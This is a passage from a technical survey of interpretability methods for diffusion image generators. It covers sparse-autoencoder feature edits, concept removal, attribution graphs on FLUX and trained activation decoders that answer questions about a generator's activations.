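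Huang's method, LOCUS, uses these results to repair failed images. GPT-4.1 identifies the property that is wrong, and an optimiser adjusts 16 tokens in the part of the sequence where that property can still change. On a benchmark of 280 prompts, this raised accuracy from 24.6% to 46.8%. Adjusting 16 late tokens instead gave 23.2%, so location made a large difference, but always adjusting the earliest tokens gave 43.6%. LOCUS alone repaired 55 prompts and the early-token method alone repaired 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second model judge, Qwen3.5-9B, put the gap between these two methods at 4.1 points, which was statistically significant. LOCUS adjusts whole activations, so it shows when an edit can work but does not test individual features.

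### Removing a concept

Concept removal is one of the most developed uses of feature interventions. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) blocked styles and objects in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the UnlearnCanvas benchmark's developers had fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 objects. They trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, each on a single block's activations from all 50 denoising steps.

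Their method selects features with the score that Surkov and colleagues later adapted for RIEBench. Here the score compares prompts that contain the concept with prompts that don't, at each step separately. A feature that is active for many concepts takes a similar share of the activity in both sets, so it scores near zero. Very few features score highly. The method selected about two per object on average, and those were enough to identify the object fairly well at most steps.

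During generation, the method changes a selected feature's coefficient $s$ to

$$s' = \gamma\,\mu_c\, s \quad \text{if } s > \mu$$

where $\mu_c$ is the feature's average on images with the concept, $\mu$ is its average on the whole validation set, and $\gamma$ is negative. If $s = 3$, $\mu_c = 2$ and $\gamma = -1$, the new coefficient is −6. The method therefore goes further than ablation and pushes the activation away from the concept. The condition leaves the feature alone in images where it is barely active.

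UnlearnCanvas uses image classifiers to judge the results. The table compares SAeUron with two methods that fine-tune the generator, ESD and SalUn. "Removed" is the share of images in which the classifier no longer recognises the unwanted concept. The other columns give the share in which it still recognises what should remain.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
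|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |

The removal rate is not enough to judge a method, as ESD's results show, because a method that ruined every picture would remove every concept. SAeUron had the best average of the ten methods on styles, but on objects it came second to SalUn, which did better on all three measures. When SAeUron removed an object, the classifier recognised the intended style in only about three-quarters of the images. This suggests that the object features also carried some of the style, or that pushing their coefficients below zero had side effects.

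Cywiński and Deja also attacked each method with prompts optimised to bring the concept back. SAeUron's removal rate barely fell, while the other methods' rates fell sharply. However, SAeUron leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the protection by leaving out the SAE. SAeUron also adds about 10% to generation time and is less accurate on concepts that were missing from the SAE's training data.

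Later methods use concept names while training the SAE. According to *SharedSAE* (2026), *SAEmnesia* (2025) encourages each target concept to concentrate in a smaller set of features. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) allows many features to represent a concept but trains the patterns for different concepts to be distinct. Either approach could reduce side effects, but both require naming the concepts before training.

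### Reducing bias

*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents DiffLens, a method for correcting bias. Bias correction needs a different measure of success because bias is a property of a whole set of images. Suppose a generator draws 80 men and 20 women in 100 pictures of "a doctor". Strongly steering every picture towards "woman" could produce 100 women, which replaces one bias with another. To reach an even split, the edit would have to change 30 of the 80 men to women and leave the other pictures alone.

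An evaluation should report the mix of people across many random seeds and the number of pictures in which something else changed. It should also include prompts that specify a gender, because a correction that turns "a male nurse" into a woman overrides the user's request.

A researcher can find a direction for such an edit automatically by contrasting two prompts. Prakash and colleagues contrasted "a photo of a Black man" with "a photo of a man" in a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, then transferred the direction to the original model. In their example, the direction changed a person's apparent race. The example doesn't establish how often this works or whether clothing and background change too, which are the questions that matter for bias.

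### Why a successful edit does not prove a label

Several labels can explain the effect of the same edit. If adding a feature puts orange and black stripes on a cat, the right label could be "tiger texture", "stripes" or "orange fur". A researcher can test which is right by ablating the feature while the model generates images of a tiger, a zebra and a fox. If "tiger texture" is right, the tiger should lose its pattern, but the zebra should keep its stripes and the fox should keep its colour.

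Many edits also change several features at once. Tinaz and colleagues changed every feature whose list contained the object's name, and RIEBench can transfer more than a hundred features. A successful edit shows that the features had the effect together, but some may have contributed nothing or worked against it. Ablating them one at a time would help identify these, although two features that have the same effect can each seem unnecessary while the other is active.

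Adding a feature's direction strongly may work for reasons that have little to do with the feature's normal role. Huang's colour direction had no special effect on the earliest tokens but almost always worked across the whole sequence. A vector can also push later layers towards a property even if the network rarely uses it that way. This also applies to directions from other sources, such as features chosen from an attribution graph or vectors obtained through an activation oracle. Ablating the feature at its ordinary strength gives better evidence of its normal role, because it removes something the network was already using.

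A failed edit can also have several explanations. If ablating a "cup" feature leaves the cup in the image, the label may be wrong, the ablation may have come too late in the generation process, or another route through the network may have supplied the same information. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information bypassed their edits through skip connections, which carry activations around the middle of the U-Net.

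## Tracing how features influence one another

Changing a feature can reveal its effect on the picture, but not what made it active. A "red" feature on the image side of FLUX might be active because of the word "red", the word "tomato", or a red area already forming in the latent. Researchers call the search for these causes circuit tracing. It began with language models, where MLPs were the main obstacle. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing features through an MLP can produce unmanageably large circuits. Transcoders avoid this problem because each of their features connects the MLP's input directly to its output.

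In June 2026, Mazur and colleagues extended this method to FLUX.1[schnell] with DifFRACT. DifFRACT produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how much earlier features contributed to one chosen feature on one prompt at one denoising step.

### Making the contributions add up

The group runs the model once on the chosen prompt and records its internal values. It then builds a copy of the first 16 blocks, holding fixed anything that would keep contributions from adding together.

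| Component | Why contributions do not simply add | What the copy uses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Its weights depend on the activations | The recorded weights |
| Normalisation | It divides each activation by that activation's own spread | The recorded divisor |
| MLP | It applies a nonlinear function | The transcoder's features, plus the recorded gap between transcoder and MLP |

The target feature's preactivation $h^*$, its score before the transcoder sets negative values to zero, is then a constant plus a sum of contributions:

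$$h^* = b^*_{\text{eff}} + \sum_{\text{src}} A_{\text{src} \to f^*}$$

The sources are active features in earlier blocks, the inputs (the noisy latent and the prompt's text vectors), and the transcoders' errors. The constant $b^*_{\text{eff}}$ includes terms such as learned offsets. Researchers can also study why a feature stayed inactive, because a negative preactivation can still be split into contributions.

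An earlier feature $i$, at block $\ell$, stream $s$ and position $p$, contributes

$$A_{(\ell,s,p,i)\to f^*} = z^{(\ell,s,i)}(p)\,\left(g^{\ell+1,s}(p) \odot \text{gate}^{\ell,s}\right)^{\top} f_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell,s,i)}$$

Here $z$ is the feature's activation, $f_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector it writes, and the gate is the multiplier that FLUX applies to the MLP's output. The gradient $g$ gives the change in $h^*$ for a small change in each number of the residual stream at that point. A feature's contribution is therefore its activation times the effect that each unit of activation has on the target.

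Suppose a source feature has activation 3 and writes $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, the gate is $(0.5,\ 1)$, and the gradient $g$ is $(2,\ -1)$. Its contribution is $3 \times (0.6 - 0.8) = -0.6$, so it lowers the target. A single backward pass from the target computes $g$ everywhere, which gives every direct contribution. The same formula covers text features that influence image features, because joint attention connects the text and image streams.

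The sum is exact only because it includes the transcoders' errors. When the group used the copy in one denoising step, with the corrections included, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.985 to the originals. When it replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders at every step and left out the corrections, the similarity fell to 0.784. The resulting images kept their composition but differed from the originals in fine detail.

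Freezing attention also limits what the graph can explain. It can trace "red" from a word to a patch of the cup, but it can't show why that patch attended to "red", which is arguably the main question when a colour ends up on the wrong object.

### Searching, merging and pruning

Each feature that contributes to the target has sources of its own, and finding them takes another backward pass. Following every route would take far too many passes, so the program ranks features by their likely influence and expands only the strongest. It divides the absolute contributions entering each feature by their total, which gives a matrix $A^{\text{norm}}$ of shares, and adds up all paths:

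$$B = A^{\text{norm}} + (A^{\text{norm}})^2 + \dots = (I - A^{\text{norm}})^{-1} - I$$

A "tomato" feature might directly supply 10% of the target's input and 40% of the input to a second feature, which supplies 50% of the target's input. The tomato feature's influence on the target is then $0.10 + 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.30$. The program uses a score built on these paths to expand 50 features at a time, up to a limit of 1,000 backward passes. It pools the unexpanded features it found into separate error entries.

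At this stage, a feature that is active on 200 patches appears 200 times. The program merges these copies by summing their contributions, and keeps a map of where the feature was active. Merging can hide a feature that raises the target from one patch and lowers it from another, because these contributions cancel. The program then prunes the graph. In each stream, it keeps the features that together carry 80% of the influence, then the connections that carry 98% of what remains. It always keeps error entries. The median sizes for targets on the image side were as follows.

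| Stage | Nodes | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| After the search | 10,356 | 1,442,714 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 272,805 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 |

One graph, including a validation test, took 30 to 60 minutes on an H100 GPU, with a median of 40. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports seconds to a minute or two per graph for attribution alone in language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 40 minutes per graph, tracing all 1.57 million features on one prompt and one step would take about 120 GPU-years, so researchers have to choose which features to trace. Mazur and colleagues have released their transcoders and code, so others can skip the training but still have to compute the graphs.

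### How much a graph accounts for

The group checked 86 graphs from its own case studies. On average, features accounted for 84% of the quantity to be explained when the target was on the text side, but only 46% when it was on the image side. For image-side targets, error entries accounted for another 30% and the inputs for 12%, and the thresholds and pruning removed the rest. An image-side graph therefore lists only some of the causes, and a missing feature may be hidden in the errors.

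Even a graph that adds up perfectly could misdescribe the original model, because it comes from the frozen copy. To test this, Mazur and colleagues took the 30 most influential features in each graph, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured how much each of the others changed. The average Spearman correlation between the graph's ranking of these effects and the measured ranking was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers compare the 0.68 with 0.72 from a related test on a language model.

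The graphs pick out strong influences reasonably well but rank weak ones unreliably. Pairs of features with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold in measured effect. The test also compared only the sizes of effects, so it didn't check whether the graphs correctly show which features raise a target and which lower it.

### The shift from text to image

Unlike language models, image generation models work in denoising steps, so a feature's sources might change as the picture forms. To check this, the group traced 20 image-side features, each on one prompt, at all four steps.

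| Step | Attribution from the text side | Attribution from the image side | Connections between the streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.1% | 14.9% |
| 1 | 28.6% | 71.4% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 88.9% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 94.6% | 2.0% |

Most of the change happens between the first two steps. This makes sense, because at step 0 the latent is pure noise and the prompt is the only source of content.

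If the graphs are right, changing a text feature should work only in the early steps. The group took the text features for "cat" and multiplied their activations by −30, either at steps 0 and 1 or at steps 2 and 3, on 12 prompts with three random starts each. Annotators who did not know which version they were viewing found the cat gone in 72.2% of the early cases and in none of the 36 late ones. Tinaz and colleagues' edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 had already shown that layout becomes fixed early. Based on the graphs, the likely reason in FLUX is that the image features depend mainly on each other by the later steps.

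### A feature that works against cats

A negative contribution in a graph may mean that one feature suppresses another. In the graph for an image-side "cat" feature, the researchers found a text feature at block 7 that is most active on the word "dog" and has many negative connections. They suspected that this feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. They tested the idea with four interventions, each on 12 prompts with three starts.

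| Prompt | Features changed | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features | −60 | Cat gone in 88.9% |
| Dog | Suppressor | −60 | Cat appeared in 0 of 36 |
| Dog | Dog features | −60 | Cat appeared in 2.8% |
| Dog | Dog features and suppressor | −20 and −30 | Cat appeared in 36.1% |

The first row confirms that the cat features matter for drawing cats. The null result in the second row is compatible with the hypothesis, since the dog features were still active and could have kept the dog in place. Removing the dog features alone seldom produced a cat either. Combining the two changes produced a cat in 13 of 36 images, even though each change was weaker than when applied alone. This success rate is much lower than in the group's few illustrated examples, where the combined change produced a cat every time.

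These results support the negative connection but don't fully establish its normal role. If the suppressor normally contributes −0.5 to a cat feature, multiplying its activation by −30 changes that contribution to +15. The edit therefore pushes towards cats instead of only removing the suppression. Setting the suppressor to zero along with the dog features would better test whether it normally prevents cats from appearing. Another useful control would be to reverse an unrelated text feature instead of the suppressor.

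### Correcting an object's usual colour

FLUX tends to draw a red sign when given the prompt "a white stop sign on the road". The graph for an image-side "red" feature suggests that this happens because text features that respond to "stop sign" increase its activation, features for "white" decrease it, and the "stop sign" features often have the stronger effect. Reversing the "red" feature alone corrects only a minority of images, so the researchers also reversed three of the text features that feed into it.

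In a harder test, the group compared four ways of choosing those three companions to see whether the graph was needed. Each method used the same number of features and the same multiplier of −80, on eight prompts with 30 starts. The best alternative to the graph was co-activation, which requires no tracing and picks text features that tend to be active alongside the "red" feature across 48 prompts.

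According to a single annotator, companion features chosen using the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, and those chosen by co-activation did so in 76.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without any intervention, 36.2% of images had the requested colour. The graph's companions destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for co-activation. When the object survived, both methods nearly always produced the right colour (95% for the graph and 98% for co-activation). The graph's possible advantage on this model is therefore that it destroys fewer objects.

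The group repeated the comparison on FLUX.1[dev], which takes 50 steps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40. A VLM labelled the images from all three models, and the table includes only cases where it judged the unedited object to be red. Each cell shows the share with the requested colour, then the share in which the object was destroyed.

| Companions chosen by | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
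|---|---|---|---|
| None ("red" feature only) | 21.6% / 0% | 19.3% / 2.4% | 22.2% / 0% |
| Activity on the prompt's words | 52.3% / 0% | 19.3% / 42.2% | 36.4% / 1.0% |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | 17.1% / 82.0% | 22.9% / 77.1% | 24.2% / 63.6% |
| Co-activation | 72.1% / 18.0% | 62.7% / 31.3% | 41.4% / 57.6% |
| Attribution graph | 79.3% / 13.5% | 81.9% / 7.2% | 65.7% / 33.3% |

The graph gave the best results on colour in all three models, and its lead was much larger on the two new ones. This is the best evidence so far that tracing an image generator helps with editing it, but it comes from at most seven prompts per model, all about one colour. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, even the edits based on the graph ruined a third of the objects.

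### Finding a better feature to edit

Graphs can also suggest a different feature to intervene on. One image-side feature at block 12 is active on reflections in water and mirrors, and its graph has a single dominant source, a similar feature at block 11. On 17 prompts with five starts each, reversing either feature removed or weakened the reflection in about half the images. When it did, the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of 44 images for the block 11 feature, but in only 18 of 48 for the block 12 feature. Reversing two other block 11 features, which ranked far lower in the graph, at the same strength changed none of the 85 images. A person browsing top images could have found either reflection feature but would have had little reason to prefer the one at block 11.

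For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the graph separated text features for the bat itself from features for its context, such as "batter" and "glove". Reversing the context features left a plain stick in 87.5% of images according to annotators, but in 37.5% according to a vision-language model. Reversing the bat features more often replaced or removed the object.

Edits to position worked well only within a narrow range of strengths. FLUX has text features for "left" and "right", and the graph for an image-side "red" feature includes whichever set the prompt attaches to the red object. With a red house on the left, multiplying the "left" features by −10 and the "right" features by 10 put the red object in the right half of the image 85% of the time. Changing the "left" features alone did so 39% of the time. At a strength of 30, the paired edit made 59 of 80 images unrecognizable.

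Colour leakage was harder to control. At the lower of two strengths, amplifying stray "red" features like those behind the blue cup turned the blue object red in only 25% of images across 16 prompts, while the surroundings turned red in 62.5%. The group explains that the stray features enter the graph on some starts and not others, so a graph from one start may be a poor guide to the next.

### Faults that tracing locates but does not repair

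FLUX's trouble with counting appears to begin on the text side. In the graph for "three red apples", the text feature for "three" dominates. For "five red apples", features for every number from two to eight are active at once. An image-side feature for "more than one" is about equally active on three apples and on five. The group also amplified other numbers on the prompts for five objects where amplifying "five" had produced too many. The average count was 4.33 for "three", 5.49 for "four", 6.44 for "five" and 8.05 for "seven". Amplifying larger numbers produced more objects, but no average matched the amplified number, so the features seem to control the count only roughly.

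With negated prompts such as "a room without a cat", FLUX left out the cat in only 8.75% of images. Amplifying the text features for emptiness raised this to 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 images, but this fix requires the researcher to know already which object should be missing.

None of the group's edits made FLUX draw square wheels. The phrase "square wheels" weakens a text feature for roundness, but FLUX still draws round wheels. On 16 prompts, the group tried reversing the roundness features, amplifying features for angular shapes on either side, and combining these edits. The closest result was a square outline around a round wheel. The group reports no success rate for this case, which was not among its ten blind-labelled experiments.

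Mazur and colleagues attribute both the square-wheel failure and the negation failure to information that never passes from the text side to the image side. Their graphs are consistent with this explanation but are not enough to confirm it. The graphs stop at block 15, so they leave out all 38 single-stream blocks, and the fault could also lie in the frozen attention weights.

### Results on other models

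FLUX.1[dev] showed almost exactly the same shift from text to image, with the image side's share of the attribution rising from 22.1% at the start to 93.9% near the end. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, that share rose only from 8.5% to 63.9%, and half of the initial attribution came from the prompt's text vectors without passing through any text-side feature.

The graphs were also less faithful on that model. The median correlation with ablation effects was 0.57, compared with 0.69 for image targets on FLUX.1[schnell]. The group repeated only the analysis over time and the colour comparison on other models, so the dog suppressor, reflection and counting results come only from FLUX.1[schnell].

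### What still needs a person

Once someone picks a target, a program handles the recording, search, merging, pruning and ablation test. In the case studies, people did almost everything else. They found targets by browsing features or contrasting two prompts, sorted the features in each graph into groups called supernodes (such as all the "cat" features), guessed at a mechanism, and designed interventions to test it. Because the cases came from an exploratory search, their success rates don't indicate how often tracing would explain a feature picked at random.

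A graph with 310 nodes and 16,000 connections is hard to read, so grouping features is a natural step to automate. Work on this so far has been on language models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses fixed rules, which are easy to inspect. It records how each feature responds across a set of prompts, applies thresholds to that record to assign the feature one of four roles, and merges features that share a role and a name.

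In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features using their descriptions. By automated measures, these groups were as interpretable as ones made by people. For 97 of 100 prompts that required an intermediate step of reasoning about capitals, the method recovered a group for that step. The researchers also had the model annotate 1,000 graphs and used a model judge to flag interesting ones for people to review, which could help with choosing cases.

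Each group of features also needs a label. *ADAG* (2026) labels a group by the input words that drive its features and the outputs those features promote, rather than by the text that activates them most. This suits a graph better because features are included in it for their influence.

No published work has tested these methods on an image generator, and adapting them would take more than new prompts. Patel and colleagues start from features that already have descriptions. For FLUX, a VLM would have to write the descriptions first, and if it labelled a feature "yarn" when the feature actually responded to small objects on white, that feature would be put in the wrong group. The score of 97 out of 100 also comes from a task whose intermediate step the researchers knew in advance, whereas nobody knew beforehand that FLUX might have a dog feature that works against cats. Even for a vision-language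 model, Gemma 3 4B, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on human experts for the last step, which is getting from the graph to a circuit.

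## Answering questions about activations with a trained decoder

Someone still has to turn an attribution graph into an explanation. Another approach does without features and instead trains a language model to answer plain-language questions about another network's activations, which it takes as input. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) applied this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For example, partway through the generation of "capital letter a", researchers can ask the decoder what colour the letter will be.

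### Origins in language models

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about a language model's activations. They fine-tuned a second language model, the decoder, on activations paired with questions and answers. The activations came from conversations in which the first model was told, for example, to act like a pirate, and the questions were about its behaviour.

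In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider mixture of about a million examples, adding yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the decoder predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. One test used language models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It also often guessed wrong, and because it was not trained to express uncertainty, a wrong guess can look just like a right answer.

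A decoder can also answer correctly by recovering the input text from the activations and then relying on its own general knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave factual questions to a LatentQA decoder built on Llama 3.1 and to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 that received the original text instead of activations. Both averaged 0.64 across six kinds of question. With another language model, Ministral, the copy without activations scored higher, at 0.68 against the decoder's 0.61. With an image generator, a decoder might recover the prompt and guess what such a picture usually contains.

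### From 1,024 patches to 64 tokens

Yamamoto and colleagues call their decoder a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO). It combines a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a small convolutional network that converts the generator's activations into a form Llama can use. The image side of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium represents a 512-by-512-pixel picture as a grid of 1,024 patches. Feeding all of them to Llama would be slow, so the convolutional network shrinks the grid in stages. It also converts the patches' vectors to the length Llama requires.

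| Stage | Grid | Numbers per position |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from one block | 32 × 32 | 1,536 |
| First convolution | 32 × 32 | 768 |
| First downsampling stage | 16 × 16 | 768 |
| Second downsampling stage | 8 × 8 | 768 |
| Final linear layer | 64 tokens in a row | 4,096 |

Each of the 64 tokens corresponds to a square of 64 by 64 pixels, although the convolutions also mix in information from neighbouring squares. Llama's input contains the block number, the timestep, 64 question marks as placeholders and the actual question. The program then overwrites each placeholder's vector $e$ with

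$$\tilde{e}_i = \lVert e \rVert\, \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert}$$

where $g_i$ is the convolutional network's output for square $i$. The rescaling gives each new vector the length Llama expects at that position. Karvonen and colleagues add their rescaled vectors to the placeholders instead of overwriting them.

DAO receives activations only from the image side of the generator, at block 8, 14 or 20 of 24. It would therefore probably miss information that hardly reaches that side, as seems to happen with the word "without" in FLUX.

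### Writing 2.5 million questions

Yamamoto and colleagues generated one image from each of 500,000 prompts and had GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, write about five question-answer pairs for each image. Two are about what the prompt specifies (PromptQA), such as what the person is repairing in "A person repairs a bicycle beside an apartment stairwell." The other three are about details visible in the image but not specified in the prompt (ImplicitQA), such as the colour of a letter, which was dark green.

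Questions with easily guessed answers would teach the decoder little, so the group gave GPT-5.6 Luna each image-specific question without the prompt or picture, and replaced the question if the model guessed the answer with enough confidence. This removed 76,155 PromptQA pairs and 12,623 ImplicitQA pairs, leaving a final set of 2,499,010 pairs.

Training adjusts the convolutional network and a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to Llama while its original weights stay fixed. For the first 1,000 updates, only the convolutional network learns, because Llama might otherwise learn to ignore the placeholders while they still contain nothing useful. The group trained a separate DAO for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28-step generation process, and each took 8.5 to 9 days to train on one A100 GPU. Accuracy generally peaked near the step a decoder was trained on and fell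 at more distant steps, so one decoder cannot cover the whole process.

### Reading the final image at step 6

At step 6, the latent is still mostly noise, with a weight of 0.913 on the noise and 0.087 on the image. The generator's prediction can be used to estimate the finished latent,

$$\hat{z}_0 = z_t - \sigma_t\, \hat{v}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the noise weight and $\hat{v}$ the predicted direction from image to noise. The group decoded this estimate into a blurry picture and gave it to a vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, as a baseline. It also ran DAO with no activations and with activations shuffled between questions. The test used 1,000 new prompts and 3,000 questions of each type. These are the accuracies at step 6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge.

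| Input | PromptQA | ImplicitQA |
|---|---|---|
| DAO, no activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| DAO, shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| VLM, decoded picture | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| DAO, correct activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

DAO also beat all three baselines at steps 13 and 21, according to GPT-5.6 Luna. Across the steps, DAO's accuracy stayed roughly level on PromptQA and tended to rise on ImplicitQA.

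Even after filtering, more than a third of the ImplicitQA answers (35.9%, first row) could be guessed from the question alone, so DAO's 66.6% is about 31 points above guessing. The comparison with the VLM is harder to interpret because DAO had trained on millions of questions about this generator's pictures, whereas the VLM had no special training on blurry estimates. Fine-tuning the VLM on the same questions would show how much of the gap comes from information that is in the activations but missing from the decoded picture.

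### What the controls leave open

The two controls show that neither the questions alone nor activations from an arbitrary picture account for DAO's accuracy. But shuffling replaces everything specific to the picture at once, including any trace of the prompt, so DAO could still be recovering the prompt and inferring likely details from it.

To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the true prompt and gave the VLM both the prompt and the decoded picture. Both models answered about 80–90% of the PromptQA questions correctly, far more than DAO, so DAO recovers the prompt only imperfectly. Yet DAO beat both on ImplicitQA at every step tested, which is hard to explain by prompt recovery plus Llama's general knowledge.

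DAO could have learned what the generator usually draws, though. If Stable Diffusion 3.5 nearly always draws a certain kind of doctor, a decoder trained on half a million of its pictures can learn that pattern, and neither baseline had this training. A stricter control would fine-tune Llama on the prompts with the same question-answer pairs. Another would generate "capital letter a" from many random starts and check whether DAO's answer changes when the letter's colour does. The published test has only one image per prompt.

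Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the ImplicitQA questions into 12 categories and found that accuracy on layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, while accuracy on texture, clothing and colour improved a lot. This fits the intervention results on other diffusion models, where layout became fixed before finer details. However, the group points out that low accuracy at an early step may mean either that the information is absent or that the decoder cannot extract it. The study also compares three separately trained decoders, with one training run each, so some of the differences may come from the training runs.

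Results on questions about whether something is present also improved little, but they need extra caution because GPT-5.6 Luna was told to ask about an absent object for only 3% of the training images. If the test questions followed the same rule, guessing "yes" would usually be correct.

### Steering through the decoder's answers

Because the generator, the convolutional network and Llama form one differentiable chain, an answer can serve as a training target. To make pictures look like pencil sketches, the group asked DAO "What medium is the image made in?" and trained a LoRA on the generator until DAO favoured "Pencil." over "Photography." For each question, the loss is

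$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(\ell(a^+) - \ell(a^-))}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that DAO assigns to an answer, $a^+$ is the desired answer and $a^-$ the undesired one. When DAO favours the desired answer by 2, the loss is 0.13. When it favours the other by 2, the loss is 2.13. A second term penalises changes in DAO's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is doing. Training takes 50 prompts, three questions and about 18 minutes per attribute.

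This also tests the decoder. If DAO relied on accidental patterns in the activations, training could produce the desired answer by creating those patterns, without making the picture look more like a sketch.

The group compared DAO with the same procedure using the VLM, and with Concept Sliders, an existing method that trains a LoRA from a pair of contrasting text phrases. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each picture had the intended attribute. The group capped the average DreamSim distance from the unsteered pictures so that a method couldn't score well by changing the whole picture. The table gives average success over eight attributes, with 32 prompts for each.

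| Method | DreamSim ≤ 0.3 | DreamSim ≤ 0.4 | DreamSim ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| DAO | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

DAO's lead under the tightest cap is large, but the comparison may favour it somewhat. For each attribute and cap, the group chose the most successful strength using the same 32 prompts it used for scoring. It tried six strengths for DAO but only four for Concept Sliders (scales of 1, 2, 4 and 8), and a scale between two of these might have achieved more within the cap. The results also vary by attribute. At a cap of 0.3, DAO succeeded on watercolour 84% of the time, compared with 19% for Concept Sliders, but it did worse than both other methods on minimal compositions. At 0.4, Concept Sliders produced watercolours every time, compared with 91% of the time for DAO.

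### Attribution patching

DAO can also help locate the parts of the generator that affect an attribute. The direct way to locate them is activation patching. A researcher generates two images, one with a red door and one with a blue door, copies a single component's output from one run into the other, and measures the change. This requires a separate intervention for every component.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Let $M$ be the measured quantity, $a$ a component's activation in one run and $a + \delta$ its activation in the other. The true effect and its estimate are

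$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \;\approx\; \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the gradient $\nabla_a M$ is constant from $a$ to $a + \delta$. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component on a pair of prompts. Mazur and colleagues' graphs for FLUX use a similar product, but their frozen copy of the model makes it exact.

In an ordinary network, the gradient changes as a patch moves the activation. For example, if $M(a) = 2a - a^2$ and a patch moves $a$ from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1, but the gradient at 0 is 2, so the estimate is twice the true effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found errors of about this size in a language model, where the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. The errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution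 Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, and suggests measuring those few directly.

Reliability also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In one, the estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.946. In the other, the kind of change predicted to have the largest positive effect actually had a negative effect.

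Yamamoto and colleagues use a version called AtP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. In the toy case, the gradients at $a = 0.25$ and $a = 0.75$ are 1.5 and 0.5, and their average of 1 gives the right answer. In practice, the method interpolates between the generator's inputs rather than between one component's activations, so it is still an approximation.

### Finding the components behind an attribute

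For the door, the measured quantity is how much DAO prefers the answer "red door" to "blue door":

$$M = \ell(\text{red door}) - \ell(\text{blue door})$$

The group scored 1,375 MLPs, attention biases, and attention heads in blocks 0 to 20. Each joint-attention head counted as two components, one for what it takes from text tokens and one for what it takes from image patches. The group used 16 prompt pairs for each of five attributes. Measuring every component directly would have taken 110,000 interventions, whereas AtP-IG needed about 2,560 backward passes, with 32 gradient points per pair.

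To check the scores, the researchers used 16 new prompt pairs per attribute and swapped in the outputs of the top components at all 28 steps. A swap counted as successful if GPT-5.6 Luna judged that the picture now had the other prompt's attribute and was not broken.

| Components chosen by | Top 4 | Top 8 | Top 16 | Top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.125 |
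| VLM | 0.325 | 0.388 | 0.588 | 0.600 |
| DAO | 0.562 | 0.650 | 0.812 | 0.863 |

With four components, DAO's choices worked for 45 of the 80 pairs and the VLM's for 26. Most of the difference comes from artistic style and wetness. The two methods tied on the main subject and were nearly equal on door colour. The VLM may do worse on style because brushwork is hard to see in a blurry estimate at step 6.

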